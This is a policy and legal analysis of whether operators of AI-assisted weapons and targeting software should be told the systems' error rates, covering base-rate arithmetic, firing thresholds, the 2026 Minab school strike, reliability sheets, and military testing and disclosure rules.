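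Fatigue could make operators more sensitive to a system's errors or more complacent about them. Most of the drone operators in the study by Wilson and colleagues began their simulated missions after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The most tired operators showed the largest gap in trust between the accurate and the inaccurate system, which suggests that fatigue made them more sensitive to errors. But the researchers divided 22 people into six groups by fatigue and system accuracy, an average of fewer than four per group, so chance could easily have produced this pattern.

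None of the volunteers was in danger, either. An operator who believes a missile is heading for the battery has a personal reason to fire that no simulation participant has, and may give a 1 percent error rate very little weight. Fear of killing a friend could have the opposite effect. The reservists who read a threat briefing became readier to see enemies even while sitting safely at a computer. Real danger would probably have a stronger effect, but researchers cannot ethically measure it directly.

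Nearly all of these experiments test one person deciding alone, but weapons operators work in crews, under orders and established procedures. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and conclude that organizations can use similar technology very differently because of their training, doctrine and rules. An operator who knows the error rate may have little freedom to act on it if the unit rewards fast engagements. No published experiment appears to have tested whole crews over several weeks, with rare errors and with the error rate disclosed to only some crews. Such an experiment would come much closer to showing how weapons operators respond to being told the error rate.

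## How an error rate should affect the decision to fire

To decide whether to fire on a track, an operator who knows the weapon's error rate also needs to estimate how many of the objects in view are likely to be hostile, and how much harm a wrong shot would do compared with the harm a right one would prevent.

### The chance that an alarm is right

Suppose software flags 95 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of all others. The table shows what an alarm means on a quiet day and during a mass attack, with 1,000 tracks in each case.

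| | 10 of 1,000 tracks hostile | 500 of 1,000 tracks hostile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Other tracks flagged | 19.8 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 98% |
| Share of unflagged tracks that are hostile | 0.05% | 4.9% |

The software is equally good in both columns. On the quiet day, about two alarms in three are wrong because there are so many harmless tracks it could flag by mistake. During the attack, nearly every alarm is right, but one unflagged track in 20 is an enemy.

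A shortcut for any base rate is to multiply the odds that a track is hostile by 47.5 when the alarm sounds, because a hostile track is 47.5 times as likely as another track to set it off (95 divided by 2). On the quiet day, the odds rise from 10:990 to 475:990, which is a 32 percent chance. At the base rate of the 2003 Iraq war, roughly 0.02 percent counting by sortie, only about 1 percent of this software's alarms would have been right.

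Crews in a war can't know the base rate exactly, but they often know something about it, such as whether friendly aircraft are due back. They can also be badly wrong. Observers on USS Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, which would make almost any approaching track look like a threat.

### A rule for firing

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, B the harm that firing prevents if the target is hostile, and C the harm that firing causes if it is not. On average, firing does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives the rule to fire only if p is greater than C/(B + C). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

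The first case is self-defense. Suppose the software flags a track as a missile heading for a barracks, where it would kill 30 people. If the track is not a missile, it is a friendly jet with a crew of two. The threshold for firing is then 2/32, or about 6 percent. On the quiet day, an alarm is right 32 percent of the time, so under the rule the operator should fire, even though the track is probably a friendly jet. With the 2003 base rate, an alarm is right only 1 percent of the time, so the operator should hold fire.

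The threshold depends heavily on what else the track could be. If the alternative is an airliner with 290 people aboard, as in the Vincennes shootdown, the threshold rises to 290/320, or about 91 percent. The interceptor's chance of hitting doesn't affect the threshold as long as it is the same for friend and enemy, because it reduces B and C in the same proportion.

Suppose a drone with the same error rates flags a van in a town where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military. Destroying a military van would prevent one death on average (B = 1), and a wrong strike would kill a family of five (C = 5). The strike is justified only if the probability that the van is military exceeds 5/6, or 83 percent, and for a flagged van that probability is 32 percent. If the strike would also kill D bystanders on average, whether or not the van is military, the threshold becomes (C + D)/(B + C). If D is 0.5, the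 threshold is 92 percent. If D is greater than B, the threshold is above 100 percent, and no degree of certainty about the van would justify the strike.

Over the town, the operator can usually look again before deciding whether to fire. Suppose a thermal camera confirms 90 percent of military vans and wrongly confirms 5 percent of civilian ones. If it confirms this van, the odds that the van is military rise by another factor of 18, and the probability reaches about 90 percent. That is enough to fire if there are no bystanders, but not quite enough if there are. This calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently. If the same cargo causes both to err, the second look adds much less evidence.

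Before a mission, a commander can use the rule to calculate the highest false alarm rate at which firing on an alarm alone is still justified. If 10 of every 1,000 objects are hostile, that limit is about 14 percent in the barracks case and 0.2 percent in the town. Software with a 2 percent false alarm rate is therefore well within the limit for the barracks but has ten times the acceptable rate for the town.

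The measured rate often does not need to be precise, either. If testers had found 6 false alarms in 300 trials, the 95 percent range for the rate would be roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percent, and the chance that an alarm is right on a quiet day could be from 18 to 58 percent. That whole range lies above the 6 percent threshold and below the 83 percent one, so neither decision would change. Uncertain figures can therefore still be useful to operators, although the range accounts only for chance variation in the trials.

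### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up deaths and counts each one equally. At exactly 6 percent, it would allow 15 friendly jets to be shot down for each missile stopped, since 30 airmen would die to save 30 soldiers. Few air forces would keep flying under those conditions. The rule also leaves out the interceptors used up by wrong shots, which may leave a battery with none when the real attack comes.

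B is easy to inflate. A commander who believes a particular launcher could decide the war can justify firing at almost anything that resembles it. This is harder to do if someone other than the person who wants to fire estimates B and C before the alarm.

The law also sets limits that no benefit outweighs. The principle of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians, even if such an attack would save many lives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. It doesn't define "doubt" as a percentage, and few lawyers think that the slightest doubt is enough to trigger the rule. But a commander could not lawfully strike a van that is 10 percent likely to be military, however large B is. The treaty also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared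 with the military advantage. The calculation can therefore rule out a strike, but a favorable result doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful.

### What a human approval adds

The value of a human approval can be calculated in the same way as a second sensor's. If 32 percent of nominated targets are correct, a reviewer who approves 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones raises that share to 68 percent among the targets that go forward. A reviewer who approves 99 percent of the correct ones and 95 percent of the wrong ones raises it only to 33 percent, although the records would show human approval for every target in both cases.

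Reviewers drift toward the second pattern when they see only the data the software used, when they have no time to check another source, or when they must explain rejections but not approvals. The 20-second checks reported for Lavender had at least two of these problems. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some people will accept wrong advice even when they have time to check it.

In the 2026 Iran campaign, according to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more time than that because many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on file for years. With 20 review teams, for example, each team could have spent 29 minutes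 on a target. The number of teams is not public, so the actual time per target is not publicly known.

Reviewers can work quickly and still check doubtful targets carefully if they spend less time on the clear ones. If reviewers have 100 hours for 1,000 targets, an even split gives each target six minutes. Spending three minutes on each of the 900 clearest cases leaves 33 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if some method reliably identifies the doubtful cases and reviewers heed its warnings.

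The issue reached Congress on September 16, 2026, at a hearing on military AI and human rights. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers, who could have described how long reviews took. The witnesses' point is logically sound, but it isn't a measurement of what happened in the campaign.

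A House defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Depending on the wording, the directive's rules on testing and training could then apply to people who approve targets in software such as Maven.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. Many people suspected that AI had chosen the target.

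No official finding on the role of software appears to be public as of early December 2026. The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not release the officer's report before November 3. The available information comes from leaks about the inquiry and from journalists' own work.

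The best-supported finding is that the target record was out of date. According to press reports in March, a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible and blamed old targeting data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show the school inside the same compound as a Revolutionary Guard base in 2013, and behind a fence with its own entrance three years later. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Reviewers checked the building several more times without correcting the record. Senator Kaine's office published a letter to Hegseth objecting that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Repeated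 reviews of the same outdated record add little assurance because each one repeats its mistake.

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other programs were to blame. The newspaper wrote that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, a smaller role than Kane and Chaudhry describe. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true. If Maven passed on a site that the database already listed as military, it repeated an old human error at high speed. This explanation is close to the view in CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What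 Happens to Human Judgment?* that outdated intelligence is the likelier cause.

The reports conflict on whether anyone received a warning. In a CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency". But according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter whose headline goes well beyond the reporting it summarizes, Bloomberg found that some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag the outdated record and that it had not. Perhaps the warnings were in a different program, or were shown to commanders but not to the staff. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was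 at fault. Palantir later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

A false alarm rate for image recognition would not have helped at Minab, because the error was in a record, but a figure for how quickly records become outdated might have. If 2 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year (an invented rate), about 18 percent of records that nobody has checked for ten years will be wrong. A warning about the age of a record is a crude version of the same information. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had that warning and set it aside, so supplying information about errors is not enough when the people in charge have decided to move fast. Because the target was a building and could not move, waiting for a new image would have done little harm to the operation unless the first hours mattered greatly for that site.

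Staff who wrongly think a program checks for old data are in a worse position than staff who know that nothing does. Bloomberg also reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm was cut from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the site. The cut removed a check that might have been independent of the database. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The new checks will also miss some outdated records, and no one has published how many.

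### What the law requires a commander to know

No treaty sets a maximum error rate for a weapon or requires anyone to tell a commander the rate, so any such duty has to come from more general rules. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

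The duty to verify targets is a strong argument for disclosing error rates. A "hostile" label may be right 32 percent of the time or 98 percent. A commander who doesn't know the error rate and has no idea of the base rate cannot tell whether the label helps verify the target. If testers have the error rate and can pass it on in one message, obtaining it is surely feasible.

An experienced officer may know well enough when a system is unreliable without being given an error rate, provided people have used the system for years. Commanders have long acted on informants, scouts and photographs without a percentage for any of them, and the law asks what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The case for acting without an error rate is weak for software that changed last week, since nobody has experience of the new version.

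The protocol also requires states to review each new weapon and decide whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that no one can direct at a specific military target is illegal in all circumstances. For most recognition software, it is harder to decide whether use would be illegal in some circumstances, and lawyers can't do so without error rates broken down by conditions. A review might approve a drone for use at sea but not in towns. That decision protects nobody unless the commander is given it as a restriction, and it may no longer hold after the next software update. It is also debatable whether software that only nominates targets is a weapon that needs such a review.

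Legal scholars disagree about how much human understanding the law requires. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that it requires less than critics assume and that autonomous weapons will in time obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which shifts the main human judgment from the individual shot to the approval of the weapon. On this view, an operator might need to know very little, but the certifiers would need to know a great deal. The reliability of their certificate would depend on the quality of the tests behind it.

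In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argued that the law does not ban opaque AI as such, but that people who can't foresee or explain what a system will do may be unable to meet their legal duties. Using a fully opaque system could therefore break the law. An error rate would answer part of this concern, because it lets a commander foresee how often a system fails even if no one can explain why, but the commander still couldn't foresee which case will fail.

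Others want firmer limits. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control of AI by the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would avoid the software's errors, but not errors already in the target records, such as the one at Minab, which was wrong long before Maven processed it.

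Kwik's position fits the evidence on fielded systems best. Heller's certification would need more detailed test results than current practice usually produces, and it would have to lapse whenever the software or the enemy changed.

### Who answers when the figure was withheld

Suppose testers knew that a drone's software wrongly flagged 6 percent of civilian vehicles in towns as targets at dusk, but nobody told the crew, and the crew destroyed a family's van at dusk. The crew has probably committed no crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, and an honest mistake about the facts is usually a defense.

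How much a commander is to blame for using a weapon without knowing its error rate depends on whether they knew the figure was missing. A commander who asked for it, was refused and sent the drone into a town anyway knowingly took a risk, and a prosecutor could call that reckless. It is harder to blame a commander who was given a certificate that the weapon had passed its tests and had no hint of a problem.

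The official who withheld the error rate may be the person most to blame and still avoid conviction. If no one who fired had a guilty mind, there may be no crime for the official to have assisted. Under international criminal law, a court can convict someone of committing a crime through an innocent agent, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the official meant civilians to die or knew that they would. Carelessness, excessive secrecy or a wish to protect a program would not normally be enough, so the official is more likely to be disciplined or dismissed than convicted.

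American law gives suppliers one reason to disclose known error rates. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects, but only if, among other conditions, they warn the government of dangers they know about and the government does not. A supplier that hides a known error rate risks losing this protection. The rule does little for civilians in a war zone. When relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat.

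The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. It would also struggle to argue that it lacked access to an error rate in its own test reports. In practice, other states have few ways to hold a powerful country responsible. The UN mission found grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, yet nine months later the US government has published no findings.

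Heller considers such accountability gaps greatly overstated and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal responsibility. Minab partly supports this view, since an ordinary database error can scatter responsibility as widely as a recognizer's error can. But when an error rate is withheld, somebody has measured it on a known date and somebody has decided who would see it. If those records survive, investigators have better evidence than they would after a soldier's confused decision in a firefight.

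### Machines and human error

People also shoot at the wrong targets, so a weapon's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some instances. Heller argues more generally that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger in check. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists. If software would kill fewer civilians than people would in the same situation, requiring a person to make the decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

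Ray Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants machines to inform the decision to fire, not make it. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgment that computing power can't supply.

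Ramos and Kendall disagree less than they seem to. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, and Kendall was talking about the Air Force. But too much confidence would be a mistake even there, because the software in the Patriot air defense system mislabeled aircraft in the kind of airspace Ramos calls predictable. Ramos is persuasive about ground combat today. The claim that no software could ever make these decisions is much harder to support, and a soldier's account of one mistaken engagement, made despite every advantage, is hardly evidence that human judgment is reliable.

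A fair comparison would test people and software in the same conditions and count both kinds of error. Little public evidence meets that standard. The 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts favored the analysts but left out false alarms. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm rose after the AI was introduced. The software may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, but the finding counts against assuming that better technology has already made strikes safer.

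The comparison also has to include how many vehicles each examines. Suppose analysts check 100 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly flag 4 percent of them, while software checks 1,000 and wrongly flags 2 percent. The software has half the analysts' error rate but produces 20 false alarms a day instead of 4. It may also find far more real targets, and whether that is worth the extra mistakes depends on B and C. A commander who is told only that the software has a lower error rate will not know that the number of wrong strikes could increase fivefold.

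## Testing and reporting practices that could inform operators

A measured error rate can affect a decision to fire only if someone records it with the conditions under which it was measured and gives it to operators before the mission. Armed forces already do this for bombs, and their experience shows that it is feasible and how it can go wrong.

### Munitions manuals and dud rates

For decades, an American interservice group has produced the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, which planners now use mostly as software. They give figures for how accurately a weapon lands, how often it works and how much damage it does to each type of target. In an invented example, a bomb works 95 percent of the time, lands close enough to the target building 80 percent of the time and then destroys it 90 percent of the time. One bomb has a 68 percent chance of destroying the building (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90),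 and two have a 90 percent chance if they fail independently, so a planner who needs a 90 percent chance orders two.

Much of the data is classified, so the manuals are an example of giving failure figures to cleared users without publishing them. The same group prepares tables for estimating harm to bystanders, but as far as is publicly known, the calculations assume that the target was correctly identified. A planner who can look up the chance that a bomb misses a command post therefore has no similar figure for the chance that software mistook a clinic for one.

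Cluster munitions can fail far more often in war than in tests. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. Tests had suggested that about 1 percent of M85 bomblets, which have a self-destruct device, would fail to explode, but in Lebanon about 10 percent did. Test ranges tend to have firm, level ground, while in war bomblets also land in trees and soft soil, sometimes after years in storage.

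In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded in the environments where it intended to use them. The limit was well written because a manufacturer could not meet it on a test range alone. But not enough replacements were ready, and the Pentagon abandoned the deadline in 2017.

### A reliability sheet for each software version

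The equivalent of a munitions manual for weapon software could be a single page. Government operational testers should write it because, as Razin and Alexander point out, manufacturers have an interest in maximizing trust. The program office would issue it with each software version. Razin and Alexander argue that operators need to understand what a system is designed to do and when they can expect it to do so, more than how it works inside. A sheet for a drone's recognizer might look like this.

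**INVENTED EXAMPLE: "Bramble" vehicle recognizer, version 7.2, June 2026**

| Conditions tested | Civilian vehicles labeled military | Military vehicles missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open country, day, dry | 3 of 300 (0.2–2.9%) | 24 of 200 (8–17%) |
| Town, day, dry | 6 of 150 (1.5–8.5%) | 30 of 100 (21–40%) |
| Town, dusk, dry | 6 of 100 (2–13%) | 20 of 50 (26–55%) |
| Rain, snow, fog or night | Not tested | Not tested |

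| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the counts mean | One trial is one vehicle driving once through the camera's view. Brackets give 95 percent ranges. |
| Known failures | Labels tractors with front loaders as armored vehicles. Labels burnt-out tanks as working tanks. |
| Changes since version 7.1 | Fewer false alarms on buses. More misses at dusk. |
| What a "military" label means in a town at dusk | If 1 vehicle in 10 is military, about half of these labels are right. If 1 in 100 is military, about 1 label in 11 is right. |
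| Confidence score | Checked only in open country by day. Hidden elsewhere. |
| Commander's order (the unit fills this in) | In towns at dusk, no strike without confirmation from a second sensor. |

With the entry on what a label means, the operator doesn't need to combine the error rates with a base rate. The entry uses the measured rates, so it is less certain than it looks, but it would still stop an operator from reading "6 percent false alarms" as "94 percent of labels are right". The commander's order is for crews who won't have time to think about percentages during an engagement.

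Medicine offers evidence that such statements are practical. American rules require makers of laboratory tests to describe characteristics such as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on the label, where appropriate. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested an AI program that checks eye photographs for diabetic disease without a doctor interpreting them. Among 819 patients, the program detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. A clinic can use both figures to decide whom to refer.

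Medicine also shows why a supplier's figure needs checking where people use the software. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. The developer had reported that the program would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it roughly 76 to 83 percent of the time. The researchers found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

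The sheet would take little time to write, but the trials behind it would take much longer. The Bramble example needs 900 vehicle passes, which would take 15 days on a test range at 60 passes a day, and those passes would not cover bad weather or night.

Research described by Razin and Alexander gives good reason to doubt that the sheet would help. Many people don't study explanations critically, and the mere appearance of transparency can raise their trust. A crew might see an official page full of numbers and assume that experts have taken care of everything. Testers can check whether the sheet helps by giving it to half the crews in an exercise and comparing how many wrong labels each half catches. If it makes no difference, they should redesign it before making it compulsory.

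### Warnings outside tested conditions

An operator may not remember what the sheet covers, or may not notice that the light has changed. Developers can build a warning that compares measurements such as light level, altitude and camera angle with the conditions on the sheet. They can also build one that compares the recognizer's internal numbers for the present image with those for its training images, and warns if they are very different. The first method is easier to check and would detect dusk. The second might also detect an unfamiliar vehicle. In untested snow, for example, the operator would see "untested: snow" instead of a score.

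Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them in untested conditions. If it mislabels 25 percent of those 100 and 2 percent of the other 900, its overall error rate is 4.3 percent. Suppose also that a warning appears for 80 percent of the vehicles in untested conditions and, by mistake, for 5 percent of the others. About 17 percent of the 125 labels with a warning would be wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the 875 without one. The experiment in which pilots received updated information about an icing aid suggests that people can use this kind of signal.

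Testers would have to measure the warning's own errors, and the warning software would use some of a small drone's limited computing power. The warning might also be on nearly all the time, because wars rarely resemble test ranges, and crews would then learn to ignore it. Testers can reduce this problem by having the software ignore differences from test conditions that don't affect errors. If the warning still stays on nearly all the time, the tests did not cover this war, and the commander should decide before the mission whether to use the weapon at all. A decoy that closely resembles a real tank would probably not trigger the warning, so operators can't treat the absence of a warning as confirmation of a target.

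### Checking confidence scores before display

Once testers have compared confidence scores with outcomes, the display can show how often similar scores were correct instead of the raw score. If 80 test objects scored between 0.90 and 0.95 and 61 of them were military vehicles, the operator would see "about 3 in 4" instead of a raw score such as 0.93. The 95 percent range for that share is roughly 65 to 85 percent, so giving it to two decimal places would be meaningless.

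Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that when experienced American weather forecasters gave a certain chance of rain, it rained on close to that share of occasions. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but a drone crew may never learn whether the software identified an object correctly, so a military would depend much more on staged trials to check the software's scores. Testing five score bands under six conditions, with 80 labeled objects for each combination, would take 2,400 objects.

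When the base rate is unknown, as in a new area, even a checked score may be far too high, so the display should hide the number. The software can still use the score to put the most doubtful targets at the top of a reviewer's list, because a score can be good enough for sorting targets even if it isn't a true probability.

### Training on the software's mistakes

Trainers could show operators recorded cases that the software got wrong and ask them to find the clue that revealed the error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested a similar idea with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with help from a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the program fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, although the training did not completely eliminate inadequate checking. The experiment was small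 and involved no weapons, but it suggests that seeing errors during training prepares operators better than a written warning that errors are possible.

Operators are unlikely to see enough errors by chance during training. If the software mislabels 1 vehicle in 100, a trainee would need to watch about 300 ordinary clips to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one mistake. Trainers therefore need a collection of recorded errors, which testers would have to supply and keep up to date.

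A course full of failures could teach operators that the software is usually wrong, and they might then ignore a correct warning of an attack. Trainers can limit this risk by splitting the course into one session that concentrates on errors, so that operators learn to recognize them, and another that shows errors at their real frequency. Trainers should tell operators which session is which.

### Retesting after updates

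A software update can make a sheet inaccurate, so someone has to decide which changes need new trials. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and the tests each must pass. If a later change follows the plan, the maker doesn't need to file a new application. A weapons program could plan its updates and tests in the same way. Retraining on a new type of truck might require a run on recorded scenes and a day of live trials, while a new camera would require the full set of trials. The crew would receive a revised sheet with a line on what had improved or worsened.

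Retesting takes time, which is a serious problem when the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks. A crew could die waiting for the paperwork on a version that works. But the program office can release the new version early and mark it "no live trials". It should also keep the older version, with its known error rates, available so that the commander can choose between them.

### Recording inputs and decisions

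Porter and colleagues recommend data recorders as part of a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", with a secure network to collect and distribute the records. They expect this to help operators and commanders, as well as testers, make decisions. A useful record for each declared target would include the image, label, score, software version, conditions and what the operator did. After some months, crews could receive error rates measured in their own theater instead of on a test range.

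At 200 kilobytes per target, records of 1,000 targets a day would take up only 200 megabytes, but recovering them is harder than storing them. An attack drone destroys its own recorder, and an enemy can capture one that crashes. Recording at the control station solves both problems as long as the video link works, but jamming can cut it. US commanders refused to attach recorders to Patriot in 1991 because they feared they would shut the system down, which is a reason to test the weapon with its recorder from the start.

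The records won't show what each object really was, so testers also need some cases with a known answer, such as friendly vehicles in exercises. They should investigate a random sample of the other cases, because a unit that chooses its own will tend to choose the ones that went well.

### Carrying field errors to other crews

Crews who discover an error need a way to tell the testers, and the testers need a way to warn everyone else using the same software. This would have helped at Dhahran, where the Army had data from Israeli crews but warned its own crews only about "very long run times". A better warning would have given both a limit and an action, such as "Restart every eight hours. After about 20 hours the system cannot track a Scud."

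People must also be willing to report their mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A military could likewise protect operators who report nearly acting on a misleading label, while still investigating unlawful strikes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of drones, also recommends feedback mechanisms that "reward candor".

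In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 changes to American policies on weapon testing, including that programs obtain continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and disagreed with one. Programs usually use such input to improve the product. Sharing the lessons with other crews is a separate job that needs its own staff, preferably outside the office that promotes the program to Congress.

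Error reports alone aren't enough to calculate a failure probability, because that also requires the total number of outputs. The recorders can supply that total later, and a warning about tractors is useful without a probability. Sending too many alerts is a greater danger. If an office forwards every report to every unit, crews will stop reading them, so it should reserve urgent messages for errors that could cause a wrong shot or a missed attack.

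### Figures for cleared operators only

None of these practices requires publication. Security officers can mark each line of a reliability sheet separately, as they already do with paragraphs in classified documents. On the Bramble sheet, the line about tractors could go to every crew, because an enemy would gain little from it. The line giving the 40 percent miss rate in towns at dusk could stay in a classified annex, because an enemy who knew the rate would move at dusk. Commanders and cleared operators would read the annex in a secure room or on the unit's planning computer. Operators without clearance would still receive the order to use a second sensor.

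This arrangement requires clearances, secure rooms and instructors' time. Some operators will also know the rule but not the reason for it, and people are more likely to break a rule that seems pointless. The commander who writes the order should therefore always see the full sheet.

Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye said the talks' final report should not be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a UN transcript. A reliability sheet describes how the software performed in trials and contains none of these. Testers can count wrong labels without seeing the code, but they need the right to run the trials and use the results, which the government has to write into the contract. A briefing at the March session, listed as a side event by the UN's disarmament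 office (UNODA, 2026), similarly presented procurement as the stage at which states put their requirements for military AI into practice.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. These duties do not apply yet, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. But if a company that supplies an army also sells similar recognition software to a police force for a high-risk use, it will have to write such a statement for the police, and the army can ask for an equivalent one covering military conditions.

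The United Kingdom's rules for its own forces address the subject more directly but less precisely. The defense ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". JSP 936, the 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts these principles into practice. A reliability sheet would be a sensible way to meet both requirements, but a briefing with no figures might also meet them, because "appropriately" and "relevant" let the people running the program decide who needs to understand the system and how well.

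In the United States, the 2026 defense bills build on Directive 3000.09, which does not require that operators be given an error rate. The Senate proposal would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, and the House proposal would extend the directive to mission planning. Neither would create that requirement, though Congress could add it to either bill.

The updated directive that President Trump ordered in June had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Steckler argues that testing and oversight should be "modernized, not eliminated", partly because soldiers will not use AI they don't trust. The point about trust is probably the most persuasive argument for a department that wants to field AI quickly, because a tool doesn't speed anything up if crews switch it off.

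### The UN talks of 2026

International rules on informing operators became weaker over the year. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that takes decisions by consensus. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was fairly specific about what people should know. It said states should ensure that others understand the "capabilities and limitations" of these weapons "in their expected use" by testing them, including in realistic simulations, and by giving operators and their chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions".

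The draft also called for understandable interfaces, measures against automation bias and a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. It did not require an error rate, but it did require mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that might have broken the law of war. Those mechanisms would not have covered a false alarm that an operator caught in time, although such near misses are among the most useful things to report.

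In a statement on the draft, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued that understanding a weapon's effects also depends on its predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and asked for these ideas to be restored to the text. It also cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations".

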